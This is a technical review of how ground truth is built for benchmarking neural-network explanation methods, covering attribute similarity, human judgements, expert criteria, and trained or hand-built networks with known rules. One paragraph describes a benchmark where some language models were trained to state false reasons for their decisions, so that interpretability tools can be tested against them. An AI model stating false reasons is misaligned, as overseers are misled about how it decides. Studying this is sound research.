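One remedy is centring, or subtracting each attribute's average over all classes before taking the cosine. An attribute that every class has then becomes 0 everywhere and no longer affects the cosine. In the example, the averages are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, which leaves (0, 0.3, −0.3) for a, (0, 0.2, −0.2) for b and (0, −0.5, 0.5) for c. The cosine is now 1 for a and b and −1 for a and c. But each similarity now depends on which other classes are in the dataset. If a and b were the only two species, centring would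 leave (0, 0.05, −0.05) and (0, −0.05, 0.05), and two nearly identical birds would have a similarity of −1. With 200 species the averages are much more stable, but removing a large family of birds would still change every similarity.

The alternative is weighting, which multiplies common attributes by a smaller number. Halving the first attribute gives a similarity of 0.99 for a and b and 0.40 for a and c. Weights don't have to depend on the set of classes, but somebody has to choose them, and should do so before the explanations are generated. Weighting can also correct for repetition, which centring can't. Many CUB-2011 attributes record the colour of one part, so an all-black bird's colour counts separately for its belly, back and wings, while the cowbird's red eye counts once.

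### Noise in the bird attributes

Wah and colleagues warn that their attribute labels are more prone to error and subjectivity than their class labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) points out that each one comes from a single crowdworker who is not a bird expert. Some options are also hard to tell apart. For the same species, some workers chose a red belly and others a rufous (reddish-brown) one.

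Averaging over a species' images removes some of this noise. With 60 images and independent errors, a frequency near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06. However, averaging does not correct recurring confusions. Suppose workers split evenly between red and rufous for a rufous-bellied species, giving (red, rufous) frequencies of (0.5, 0.5), while a red-bellied species gets (0.9, 0.1). The cosine similarity between the two species on these attributes is 0.78, but would be 0 with perfect labels.

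Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how closely the annotations agree with each other. They used a common simplified version of the data, which keeps 112 of the attributes and gives every image of a species the same label by majority vote. The majority label matched the worker's answer for the individual image about 82% of the time. Keeping only the roughly 55% of answers that workers were most certain of raised the match to just 84%, so hesitant workers are not the main cause of the disagreement.

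Saralajew and colleagues found three causes of mismatches between a worker's label and the majority label. Some parts are out of sight in a given photograph, workers sometimes mark attributes of parts that the photograph doesn't show, and majority voting erases real variation within a species, such as differences between males and females. In about 65% of the mismatches, the worker had marked an attribute as present when the majority label marked it as absent. Agreement was lower for fine shapes and tails than for overall colour and size.

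If 70% of a species' images show a crest because only the males have one, the majority label is wrong for 30% of the images even when every worker is right, while a frequency of 0.7 describes the images correctly. The 82% is therefore not an error rate for the frequency vectors, and this is a good reason to prefer frequencies to majority votes. Hidden parts distort both. If a species always has black legs but they are visible in only 30 of 60 photographs, and workers mark them as black in 27 of those, the frequency is 0.45 over all images but 0.9 over the images that show the legs. Two species that people usually photograph while swimming could seem similar in the labels partly because workers marked few leg attributes for either. Since the workers also recorded when they couldn't see a part, a benchmark can leave those answers out.

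A simple way to check the remaining noise is to split each species' images at random into two halves, build a similarity matrix from each half and correlate the two matrices. We shouldn't expect an explanation method to match the labels much better than the two matrices match each other. This check catches random errors but not systematic ones such as confusing red with rufous, which would appear in both halves.

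### Human odd-one-out judgements

Researchers can also ask people about similarity directly. Ratings on a scale are hard to compare because one person's 7 is another's 5, so researchers often show three objects and ask which is the odd one out. *From photos to sketches*, a study of how people and networks process drawings, measures the similarity of two objects as the fraction of trials containing both in which people picked the third. If a husky and a wolf appeared together in 40 trials and people picked the third object in 34, the similarity is 0.85, compared with 0.33 expected from random choices.

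*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) presents the largest collection of this kind, with 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects. Asking about every possible set of three once would take 1.06 billion trials. Since each trial covers three pairs, the collection has about eight trials per pair on average, too few for a reliable proportion.

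Hebart and colleagues therefore fit a model that gives each object a value of zero or more on 66 dimensions, many of them easy to name, such as "plant-related" or "colourful". The more two objects have in common on these dimensions, the higher the probability the model assigns to people keeping them together. The model's predictions fill in the whole matrix, so most labels are estimates for pairs that few people judged.

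The model correctly predicted 64% of choices it had not seen, compared with 33% for guessing. This is close to the limit of about 68% set by disagreement between people. When the same person saw the same three objects again, their choices matched 86% of the time, although the repeats came so soon that memory may have helped. The gap between 68% and 86% suggests that people differ consistently in what they consider similar, which a matrix averaged across people does not show.

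These judgements also depend on context. People will almost always group a husky with a wolf when the third object is a teapot, but may not when it is another dog. A benchmark can account for this by recomputing the similarities from the published data using only animals as third objects. People also judge more than appearance. *From photos to sketches* deliberately gave participants no instructions about what to base the choice on, and the 66 dimensions of Hebart and colleagues' model mix visual properties with knowledge about what things are for. The labels are therefore a good standard for how people think of objects, but a less certain one for an image classifier, which may not have access to some of that knowledge. The data also cover everyday objects with common American English names, so they can't replace attributes for 200 species of birds.

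### Expert criteria

Crowdworkers don't know what counts as similar in specialised fields. Radiologists think in terms of lungs and collarbones, and cosmologists looking at a map of matter in the universe think in terms of voids (large empty regions) and clusters (dense spots). In *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2025) worked with experts to write down such criteria for six datasets from medicine, cosmology and psychology. FIX compares the groups of pixels, words or time steps that a method proposes with the groups that experts use, rather than comparing pairs of classes.

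Where experts have marked regions, a proposed group's score is its overlap with the best-matching expert region, divided by the total area the two cover. Each pixel then gets the average score of the groups that contain it, or 0 if there are none, and the final score is the average over all pixels. Suppose an image has four pixels, and a surgeon marks pixels 1 and 2 as the liver and 3 and 4 as the gallbladder. A method that proposes {1, 2, 3} and {4} gets 2/3 for the first group and 1/2 for the second, so the image scores (2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/2)/4 = 0.625. Where nobody has marked regions, a formula replaces them. On the matter maps, for example, it rewards groups that are purely void or purely cluster.

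Jin and colleagues conclude that popular methods align poorly with expert knowledge, and their results support this with some reservations. On images of gallbladder surgery, the best real method, a large segmentation model, scored 0.36, but putting the entire image into one group scored 0.46. On the matter maps, random groups and nearly every method scored 0.55, so the criterion hardly distinguishes between them. Many of the methods also only divide the input into pieces, such as square patches or sentences, without using the network that makes the prediction. Their low scores show that such pieces are poor building blocks for an explanation, but not that attribution methods misdescribe their models.

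Expert criteria are the most relevant labels for the people who will use the explanations, but they are also the most expensive. Experts can also disagree, a problem that Jin and colleagues leave for later work. Because of the expense, models do some of the labelling. Jin and colleagues found no chest X-ray dataset with both diagnoses and outlines of the anatomy, so they used a pretrained network's outlines as the expert labels. For politeness, psychologists supplied the lists of polite and rude words, but a language model's vectors determine how close a proposed group of words is to each list.

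### Another network as the judge

Many benchmark builders go further and take the similarities themselves from a network. This is the quickest method, because a pretrained model can produce a vector for any class name in seconds. In the *QPM* paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues did this for ImageNet, which has no attribute annotations. They gave each class name to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and used the cosine between the resulting vectors as the similarity.

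Norrenbrock and colleagues report that CLIP gave high similarities to names that share a word, such as "lion" and "sea lion" or "ski" and "ski mask". Two ImageNet classes, a bird and a machine, are both named "crane". Rottweiler and Doberman, two breeds that look much alike, ranked 828th among all pairs, behind hog and tank, lemon and yawl (a sailing boat), and hamster and snail. To include the two dogs, the researchers had to count the top 1,250 pairs as similar, including many that are not. They conclude that these failures show the value of human annotations.

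A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but the labels would still depend on a neural network's unexplained judgement, which they are meant to avoid. Suppose the labelling model and the network under test both learned from web photographs in which huskies pull sleds, and both represent "husky" as closer to "sled" than to "wolf". An explanation that reproduces this order gets full marks, because the benchmark treats the shared bias as ground truth. If only the network under test has the bias, a faithful explanation loses marks. The score therefore measures agreement between the two networks, and we can't tell from it whether they agree because they are right.

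Using a network to label similarity is most circular when that network is the one under test or a part of it, for example when CLIP supplies both the concepts of a classifier and the labels for scoring them. It is less circular in the ImageNet case, since CLIP's vectors came from class names while the classifier received only images. If only a network can supply the labels, it should at least have learned from different data, and its similarities should first pass a test where human labels exist. One could compute CLIP similarities for the 200 bird names, compare them with the attribute matrix, and use CLIP elsewhere only if the two agree well.

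### When taxonomy and appearance disagree

A taxonomy groups things by what they are, not by the colour, shape and surroundings visible in a photograph. Brust and Denzler note that an orchid and a sunflower are close in WordNet because both are flowers, but look quite different. It is also common for things that look alike to be far apart in a taxonomy. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) reports that an image network placed a soccer ball close to a football helmet, though the two are far apart in WordNet. For the Egyptian cat, however, the network and WordNet gave much the same neighbours. Filus and colleagues found networks that represented a toucan as similar to a green mamba, perhaps because of green markings and similar habitats, and a bolete mushroom as similar to a coral reef, probably because both grow in clumps.

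Brust and Denzler found a rank correlation of only 0.23 between taxonomic and visual similarity over all pairs of CIFAR-100 classes. A rule that records only whether two classes are the same gave 0.17. The taxonomic correlation is low partly because the visual score averages five measures, including crude pixel-by-pixel differences, that barely agreed with each other (0.17 on average). Taxonomy was better at predicting which classes image networks confuse, with a correlation of 0.39 against 0.21 for the same-or-different rule.

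The three pairs with the strongest disagreement all combined "forest" with an animal. Photographs of the animal usually have trees in the background, so the images look alike, but the two nouns are only distantly related in WordNet. Brust and Denzler suspect that the disagreement comes partly from reducing a photograph to one noun, since a full description of a deer among trees would resemble a description of a forest.

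The choice between the two kinds of similarity should depend on what information the network can use. An image classifier has only pixels, so labels of visible attributes suit it best. A taxonomy only approximates visual similarity, and its errors will lower the scores of faithful explanations. For a language model, which learns from how people write about things, taxonomic distance or human judgements of meaning are more appropriate. If an image dataset has only a taxonomy, it is safest to use pairs that are very close or very far apart. Two retrievers are close in WordNet and look alike, while a retriever and a garbage truck are far apart in WordNet and look different, so a test built on such pairs doesn't depend on which kind of similarity is right. Pairs for which the two kinds disagree, such as orchid and sunflower, belong in a separate list. Explanations for these pairs can help show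 which kind of similarity a network follows, but they shouldn't affect a method's score.

If even the labels at the extremes of similarity are doubtful, class membership alone is better than a detailed matrix that may be wrong. When Brust and Denzler shuffled the classes in their taxonomic matrix, its correlation with visual similarity disappeared, while simply labelling pairs as same-class or different-class still gave a correlation of 0.17.

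## Making sure the model uses what the labels describe

Even accurate labels are the wrong standard for an explanation if the network relies on something else. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, argue that comparing explanations with human-defined ground truth mainly evaluates the model and only secondarily the explanation method. To avoid this, benchmark builders change the training data so that a network has to use a known feature, or they build the network to follow a known rule.

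### One explanation method, three scores

In one benchmark, radiologists outlined signs of disease on chest X-rays. Its builders found that heatmaps often missed the outlines, and concluded that doctors couldn't rely on the heatmaps. In response, Baniecki and colleagues, who suspected that the networks might be at fault, trained a network to recognise 14 findings, then trained two copies of it further. In one copy, they penalised heatmaps that differed from the radiologists' outlines. In the other, they inverted the outlines, which pushed the heatmaps outside the areas the radiologists had marked.

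All the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which combines the activations of a late layer, weighted by how strongly the class score depends on them. The hit rate is the share of images in which the most highlighted point lies inside the outline. AUC measures the network's accuracy as the probability that it scores a random image with the condition higher than a random one without it.

| Network | Collapsed lung tissue: AUC | Hit rate | Widened area around the heart: AUC | Hit rate |
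|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Heatmaps pushed inside | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Heatmaps pushed outside | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

A researcher would think well of Grad-CAM after testing it only on the second network, but reject it after testing it only on the third. It is less clear what the extra training changed. Baniecki and colleagues point out that others had altered explanations without reducing accuracy, so these networks may have learned to use different parts of the X-ray, or only to produce different heatmaps. Either way, the hit rate can't be credited to Grad-CAM alone, because it also depends on the network.

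A network can also solve a task perfectly without using the labelled feature. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer showed this in 2021 for graph neural networks, which process points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Benchmarks for these networks often plant a small pattern (motif) in each graph and score explanations on whether they highlight it. Suppose graphs of class 0 contain motif A and graphs of class 1 contain motif B. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes how a network can detect only B and assign every other graph to class 0. For example, its score for class 1 could start at 1 if B is present and 0 otherwise, then have 0.5 subtracted, giving 0.5 for every graph with B and −0.5 for every graph with A. This network classifies every graph correctly without using A, so a faithful explanation would not highlight A and would fail the benchmark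 on half the graphs.

Faber and colleagues also warned that a method can find the motif regardless of what the network did. If the motif surrounds the point that the network classifies, the method only has to return that point's nearest neighbours. The motif may also be larger than the network needs. In a common benchmark, the accepted answer is a "house", a square with a triangle on top, but *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction almost as reliably. An explanation that returned only the triangle would score lower for omitting points that the network may not need.

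### Making one feature indispensable

A network may ignore a known feature that has been added to its data. Even if a watermark appears on every X-ray that shows cancer, the network could still base its diagnosis on the tumours. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) address this problem by making the original features unreliable. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the watermark to images whose new label is positive. With r = 0.8, a network that uses only the tumours has an expected accuracy of at most 80%, so one with near-perfect accuracy must be using the watermark. With r = 0.5, the tumours carry no information about the new labels.

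In their bird experiments, Zhou and colleagues tested each network on 200 images. With r = 0.5, a network that ignored the added feature would have less than one chance in 10<sup>43</sup> of getting 190 right, so luck is not a realistic explanation for a score that high.

The expected answer must cover every place where the alteration could appear, in both classes, because a network can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the negative class. The score is the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls in this region. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate similar bird species with r = 0.5 and one of five alterations: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise, or a watermark. For the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all the attribution should have been in the altered region. SHAP, which approximates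 Shapley values, did best of five heatmap methods. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of the attribution there on average, compared with 40% expected from random attributions. Methods tended to find the watermark more easily when it was present than when the network was relying on its absence.

The same approach works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network was right over 97% of the time, so it must have used the articles. Some researchers explain a network's output by its attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. Over 11 training runs, the articles received 10.3% of the attention on average, compared with their 7.9% share of the words. Someone looking for the words with the most attention would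 usually have missed them.

If the original features still help predict the label, the right division of credit is less obvious, but Shapley values give a minimum for the altered feature's share. For a perfectly accurate network with r = 0.8, revealing the watermark first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. Revealing it after the rest of the image raises accuracy from at most 0.8 to 1, a gain of at least 0.2. The average gain is at least 0.35, so the watermark should get at least 70% of the credit for the total gain of 0.5. Many heatmaps gave the altered feature less than the minimum, including SHAP's for alterations other than the watermark.

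High accuracy proves that the network uses the altered region, but not which property of the region it uses, so the similarity labels may be based on a different property. For example, if one class is marked with a red circle and another with an orange circle, a benchmark builder may label the classes similar because of the shape, while the network uses only the colour. Varying the colour within each class would stop the network from relying on it, provided that the shapes still differ enough to identify the classes.

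### Comparing two networks on the same picture

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, leave the labels alone and ask only whether a feature matters more to one network than to another. Their benchmark, BAM, consists of 100,000 pictures made by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. Each of ten kinds of object appears equally often in each of ten kinds of scene. One network learns to name the object and the other to name the scene. Removing either part shows what each network needs:

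| Network | Object in scene | Object on grey | Scene without object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing would give 10% accuracy. BAM scales the heatmap to run from 0 to 1, and all its scores then use the average attribution over a region.

- The model contrast score is the average attribution of the object for the object network minus that for the scene network. If a method gives the dog 0.6 for the first and 0.2 for the second, it scores 0.4.
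- The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It is the percentage of pictures in which the pasted object gets less attribution than the piece of scene it covers gets when the object is absent. Random regions score about 50%.
- The input independence rate uses a dog-like patch, optimised so that adding it hardly changes the network's outputs. The score is the percentage of pictures in which the patch changes the region's average attribution by less than 10%.

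A method that returns the same heatmap for both networks gets a model contrast score of 0, even if the heatmap looks sensible. Grad-CAM did well on all three scores. Plain sensitivity analysis did well on the two input scores but poorly on model contrast. Most of the other heatmap methods highlighted the useless patch in more than 80% of pictures.

Yang and Kim also varied how useful the dog was. When they pasted dogs only into bamboo forests, removing the dog cut the scene network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten scenes, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. A method should therefore give the dog more attribution in the first network. Grad-CAM's scores followed these drops closely.

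Zhou and colleagues object that a grey background is unlike anything in the training data, so the scene network may fail on it partly because the input is unfamiliar. They also object that a background with a dog-shaped hole still shows that there is a dog, so the outline belongs to both the object and the scene. I think these objections weaken the absolute claims more than the comparison. The contrast score only requires the object network to depend more on the object than the scene network does, and this still holds.

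### Setting the weights by hand

A trained network can fail to use some of the features its designers meant it to use, even on a trivial task. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with a large shape in the centre and a small one near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, but when shown the shapes separately, it was always right on the small ones and no better than chance on the large ones.

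They therefore designed a network that reports which of several colours covers the most pixels, and set its weights themselves. To recognise a colour, the network must detect exact values, such as 5, using only ordinary network operations. One group of neurons computes max(0, x − 4) − max(0, x − 5), which is 1 if a whole number x is above 4 and 0 otherwise. For x = 4, 5 and 7, this gives 0, 1 and 1. A second group does the same for numbers above 5. Subtracting its output from the first leaves 1 for x = 5 and 0 for every other whole number. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify a colour, and later layers count the pixels. Pixels of the winning colour then support the answer, pixels of competing colours count against it, and background pixels have no effect.

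This let Zhang and colleagues check two popular tests of faithfulness that need no ground truth. The deletion test removes pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest and tracks the predicted probability of the class. The probability should fall quickly if the explanation is good, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Suppose an image has four pixels. Removing them in one method's order takes the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while another method's order takes it from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The areas are 0.275 and 0.525, so the first method scores better. The insertion test starts with a blank image and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

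Removing a pixel usually means painting it black. Zhang and colleagues built their network to give unpredictable outputs for any colour it was not designed for, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs. Black was one of those colours, because the true background was a very dark grey. Of eight explanation methods, integrated gradients ranked seventh against the ground truth but first on both the insertion and deletion tests.

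The reported rank correlation with the ground truth was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. The ranks printed in the paper give −0.36 and −0.19, so either the ranks or the correlations contain an error. Either way, the tests were poor guides here. When the network ignored unfamiliar colours, the reported correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.61. In a simpler task with a black background, where counting white pixels was part of the rule, they reached 0.94 and 0.98, though with modified versions of the tests.

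Integrated gradients may give contradictory results because it measures each feature's contribution to a change from a baseline input, often a black image. The method moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps, averages the slope of the output for each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the feature's total change. For a network that computes x², an input of 3 and a baseline of 0 give an average slope of 3 and an attribution of 3 × 3 = 9. With a baseline of 1, the average slope is 4 and the attribution is 4 × 2 = 8.

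Integrated gradients failed Zhang and colleagues' check against the ground truth with a black baseline, but passed with the true background colour, dark grey. The paper is inconsistent about which baseline the ranked version used. If it was black, the method and the two tests were all measuring the effect of turning pixels black, and in this network turning background pixels black does affect the output. The ground truth instead assumes a comparison with dark grey. A benchmark builder has to state what an absent feature looks like, even when every weight is known.

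### Language models with known rules

Setting weights by hand becomes impractical for larger tasks, so some builders train a network to follow a chosen procedure internally. InterpBench (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) does this for small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Suppose the rule is to answer "yes" if two letters match, and the designers assign the comparison to one component. During training, they run the network on "A A" but replace that component's activations with those from a run on "A B". They train the network to answer "no" in this case, as the rule now requires. They also train it to keep its answer when they swap activations in components that should play no part. Unlike in AttributionLab, the weights come from training, but the designers still know which components carry out the rule.

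Pando, a 2026 benchmark, fixes the rule each model is trained to follow but not how the model computes it internally. It contains more than 720 language models trained to make yes-or-no decisions by following decision trees, which check a few fields of the input in turn. For example, a tree for loans might check a person's income and then their debts, and ignore their age. Some models also learned to state their true reasons, some to state false ones, and some to give none. An AI agent receives a fixed set of inputs and decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability method, and predicts the model's decisions on new inputs.

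The version without such output is the black-box baseline. When the stated reasons were false or absent, gradient-based methods beat it. The best signal was the size of the gradient, or of a related relevance score, summed over all the words in a field. The methods that did not use gradients, including several based on sparse autoencoders, did not beat the baseline.

A breakdown of the scores suggests why. Whether a field affected the decision accounted for about 56% of the variation in the relevance scores, but less than 2.5% of the variation in the outputs of the non-gradient methods. For the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, the field's name accounted for about 47%. The non-gradient methods seem to have described what the model represented about a loan application, regardless of which fields it used to decide. This is a serious problem for benchmarks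 based on labelled similarity, because "income" and "salary" can have similar representations in a model that uses neither.

The developers did not retrain the sparse autoencoders and similar tools for each model, so the negative results may not hold for better-fitted tools. The gradient methods had an easy task in one respect, because each relevant field occupied its own words. A rule about the tone of a whole letter would be harder to locate.

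### Features that help without carrying a signal

Sometimes the network uses a feature that has no relation to the class at all. Stefan Haufe and colleagues explain such suppressor variables with a linear model of two features. Suppose the signal s is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The first feature is s + d, where d is noise, and the second is d alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers s exactly:

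(s + d) − d = s

If s = 1 and d = 3, the features are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. If s = −1 and d = 3, they are 2 and 3 and the output is −1. The second feature is useless by itself because the noise is the same for both classes. But without it the output in the second case would be 2, and the model would choose the wrong class.

Haufe's remedy for linear models is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. If s has variance 1 and d has variance 9, the first feature has variance 10, the second has variance 9, and their covariance is 9. Multiplying the weights, 1 and −1, by this matrix gives the first feature an importance of 10 − 9 = 1 and the second an importance of 9 − 9 = 0.

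XAI-TRIS (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) applies this idea to images that contain Tetris shapes. The benchmark has one linear task and three non-linear ones, such as deciding whether two shapes have the same or opposite brightness. Some backgrounds consist of smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, so a network can use pixels beside a shape to cancel the noise on top of it. But the ground truth contains only the shapes. Popular explanation methods often did no better than random heatmaps or simple edge detectors, and explanations for the same task differed greatly between networks with different designs.

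Whether highlighting a suppressor is an error depends on which of the two notions of ground truth the benchmark uses. The highlight misleads someone who wants to know where the signal is, but it correctly describes the model. The low scores on XAI-TRIS are therefore strong evidence against using heatmaps to discover class-related features, and weaker evidence that heatmaps are unfaithful. Similarly, if a network classifying photographs of animals uses the background to correct for the colour of the light, a faithful heatmap may highlight a lawn unrelated to the species.

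### Newer benchmarks with measured and hand-built answers

Two further benchmarks from 2026 show how much depends on how importance is defined and how a network implements its rule. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use synthetic birds with removable parts. They include incomplete birds in the training data so that the network is used to them, which addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs in insertion and deletion tests. They extend the approach to tables of numbers and to time series, which they make by tracing each bird's outline as a sequence of distances from its centre.

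No method scored highest on all three kinds of data. RISE, which hides random parts of the input and records how the output changes, did best on time series, with an overlap of 0.52 with the ground truth. Sensitivity analysis did best on tables, scoring 0.98 against 0.78 for the next method. The table result follows almost directly from how the benchmark defines the ground truth, which is the change in the network's output when one feature drops by a hundredth of its range. Sensitivity analysis measures the slope of the output with respect to each feature, and that slope predicts the change. For example, if the slope is 2, lowering the feature by 0.01 lowers the output by about 0.02. Another method might have done best if the benchmark had set the feature to zero instead.

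In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) remove the doubt that Faber raised. They set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand so that each detects one chemical motif in real molecules. In tests on millions of molecules, including many chosen to resemble the motif, the networks made no mistakes. An atom whose input is all zeros has no effect on these networks, so integrated gradients has a valid baseline by design.

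Each network has two versions that make the same decisions. The first takes the maximum over the atoms, so when a molecule contains the motif twice, the gradients reach only one copy. The second combines evidence from all the atoms. Integrated gradients ranked every motif atom above every other atom in all the tested molecules for only one of the 14 motifs with the first version, but for 11 with the second. When Matuszek and colleagues added redundant calculations about neighbouring atoms to one of the networks, its predictions stayed the same, but the attributions spread to atoms outside the motif.

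Two networks can thus follow the same rule and make the same decisions while a method explains only one of them well. Matuszek and colleagues advise against using WOMBAT as a leaderboard because nobody knows how often such failures occur in trained networks. WOMBAT is more useful for finding out why a method fails.

### Realism against certainty

A trained network is realistic but may not have learned the intended rule. Building the network by hand guarantees that it follows the rule, though it may follow it in a way that no trained network would. The colour counter, for example, depends on exact pixel values, and small changes of colour can switch its detectors off. An explanation method's success on the colour counter is therefore little evidence that the method will work on photographs.

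A method's failure on a hand-built network is more informative than its success. One clear counterexample refutes the claim that a method works for any network, provided that the benchmark and the method define an absent feature in the same way. Hand-built networks are therefore good for rejecting general claims and diagnosing errors. For choosing between methods, Zhou and colleagues' approach seems the better compromise, because their networks learn in the ordinary way from mostly natural images and the limit on accuracy provides evidence of what the networks use. The drawback is that the feature is artificial, so it may be easier or harder to explain than a muzzle or a wing.

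Neither approach directly validates labels for an existing classifier. For that, someone has to test the classifier itself, and can only test cues that they think of. Nobody had suspected the padded borders of the aeroplane pictures before the cluster analysis pointed to them. A check before scoring can still catch the most likely failures:

1. For each pair labelled similar, write down what the classes share, such as the heads of huskies and wolves, and what else might identify them, such as lawns and snow.
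2. Measure the network's accuracy on new images of each class. Leave out classes that it often confuses with unrelated ones. Confusion between huskies and wolves is no reason to exclude them, since it may come from the similarity under test.
3. Change one cue at a time. Move the wolves onto lawns, then restore the snow and cover their heads. If the wolf score falls from 0.9 to 0.8 after the first change and to 0.3 after the second, the network relies mainly on the head. If the figures are the other way round, the label doesn't describe what the network uses. Do the same for the huskies, because both classes have to depend on the shared feature.
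4. Repeat the edits with a different filling, such as a blur instead of a grey patch, and make edits of the same size to parts that shouldn't matter. If these also cause large drops, the network may be reacting to the editing.
5. Fix the pass mark before computing any explanations, and report how many pairs failed. Otherwise it is easy to keep the pairs that favour a preferred method.
6. Train a second network of the same design on images with reassigned labels and a known mark, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, and run the explanation methods on it first. If a method can't find the mark there, its score on the original network will be hard to trust.

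## Scoring the nearest examples an explanation picks out

The simplest score needs only one label per example. An explanation method returns the training example it ranks as most similar to an input, and the score is how often that example has the right label. If a network classifies a photograph as a cat and the method returns a training photograph of a dog, the explanation amounts to "this is a cat because it resembles a dog", which few users would accept. Hanawa and colleagues built two tests on this idea and used them to compare 14 similarity measures.

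### The identical class and identical subclass tests

In the identical class test, a measure passes on an input if the training example it ranks first belongs to the class that the network predicted, even when that prediction is wrong. If the network mistakes a deer for a car, the measure passes by ranking a training picture of a car first.

This test is too easy when classes are broad. If a network only has to separate animals from vehicles, a frog passes as the explanation for a cat. The identical subclass test therefore merges the original classes at random into two groups, A and B, and trains the network to tell only the groups apart. An explanation passes only if its first-ranked example shares the input's original class. Hanawa and colleagues use only inputs that the network assigns to the correct group. In one run on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, group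 A held cats, dogs, horses, aeroplanes and trucks, and group B held birds, deer, frogs, cars and ships.

The classes are merged at random because a natural grouping would favour whichever measures happened to suit it. Random merging also leaves no single feature that separates the two groups, whereas a network could separate animals from vehicles by fur and metal alone, without representing any particular animal. However, the network doesn't have to distinguish a cat from a dog when both are in group A.

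Hanawa and colleagues' two-dimensional plots are only weak evidence that the networks represented the subclasses anyway, but their scores are better evidence. On the merged CIFAR10 classes, comparing pixels by cosine similarity recovered the original class 29% of the time, while comparing all the hidden layers of their largest network recovered it 71% of the time. Those layers therefore carry information about the subclasses that comparing pixels misses.

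A measure can also pass the subclass test by luck. With K original classes of equal size, a measure that always returns a random example from the correct group passes 2/K of the time. That is 20% for ten classes and 50% for four, so a score of 0.5 can be good with ten classes but is no better than chance with four.

### What the measures scored

Hanawa and colleagues ran experiments on two image datasets (handwritten digits and CIFAR10), two text datasets (questions and news articles) and two tables of measurements. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) and one or two neural networks. They repeated each test ten times, each time training on a random subset of the data and drawing 500 test inputs.

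Some measures compare raw inputs or activations. Others use the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is for a labelled example. The gradient of the loss lists how steeply the loss changes with each of the network's weights. Gradient cosine is the cosine similarity between two examples' gradients, and it is high if training on either example would adjust the weights in much the same way. For a test input, the gradient uses the predicted class as the label. Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out a training example. They use the same two gradients but correct for the curvature of the loss before taking the dot product.

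| Measure | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, which had the highest average on both tests. Its subclass scores varied widely, from 97% or more on the digits to between 39% and 54% on CIFAR10. They also tried a stricter version in which all ten top-ranked examples must have the right label. With a small network on CIFAR10, gradient cosine passed this version 92% of the time for classes but only 1% for subclasses.

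### Why dot products fail

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and their cosine similarity. When a measure ranks training examples for one input, the input's own length is the same in every comparison, so the ranking depends on each training vector's length times its cosine. A cosine can't exceed 1. Example j therefore beats a better example i whenever

length of i < length of j × cosine between j and the input

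Suppose the input's vector is (3, 4), a similar training example has (4, 3) and an unrelated one has (100, −60). Their dot products with the input are 24 and 60, so the unrelated example ranks first. Their cosine similarities are 0.96 and 0.10, which rank them correctly.

This is why influence functions kept returning the same few images. On CIFAR10, for example, they returned the same picture of a truck for images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird. The truck's vector had a cosine of at most 0.0001 with each of theirs, but a length of 3,585.

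In logistic regression, for example, the gradient's length is the length of the input times the length of the residual, which is the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. With two classes, if the correct class gets a probability of 0.99, the residual is (−0.01, 0.01). If it gets 0.1, the residual is (−0.9, 0.9), which is 90 times as long. The longest gradients therefore tend to belong to examples the model fits badly, such as odd or mislabelled ones.

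Cosine similarity ignores length, and with it Hanawa and colleagues' averages improve for every kind of vector:

| Vectors compared | Class: dot product | Class: cosine | Subclass: dot product | Subclass: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.336 | 0.669 | 0.346 | 0.621 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.579 | 0.888 | 0.284 | 0.636 |
| All hidden layers | 0.630 | 0.871 | 0.488 | 0.738 |
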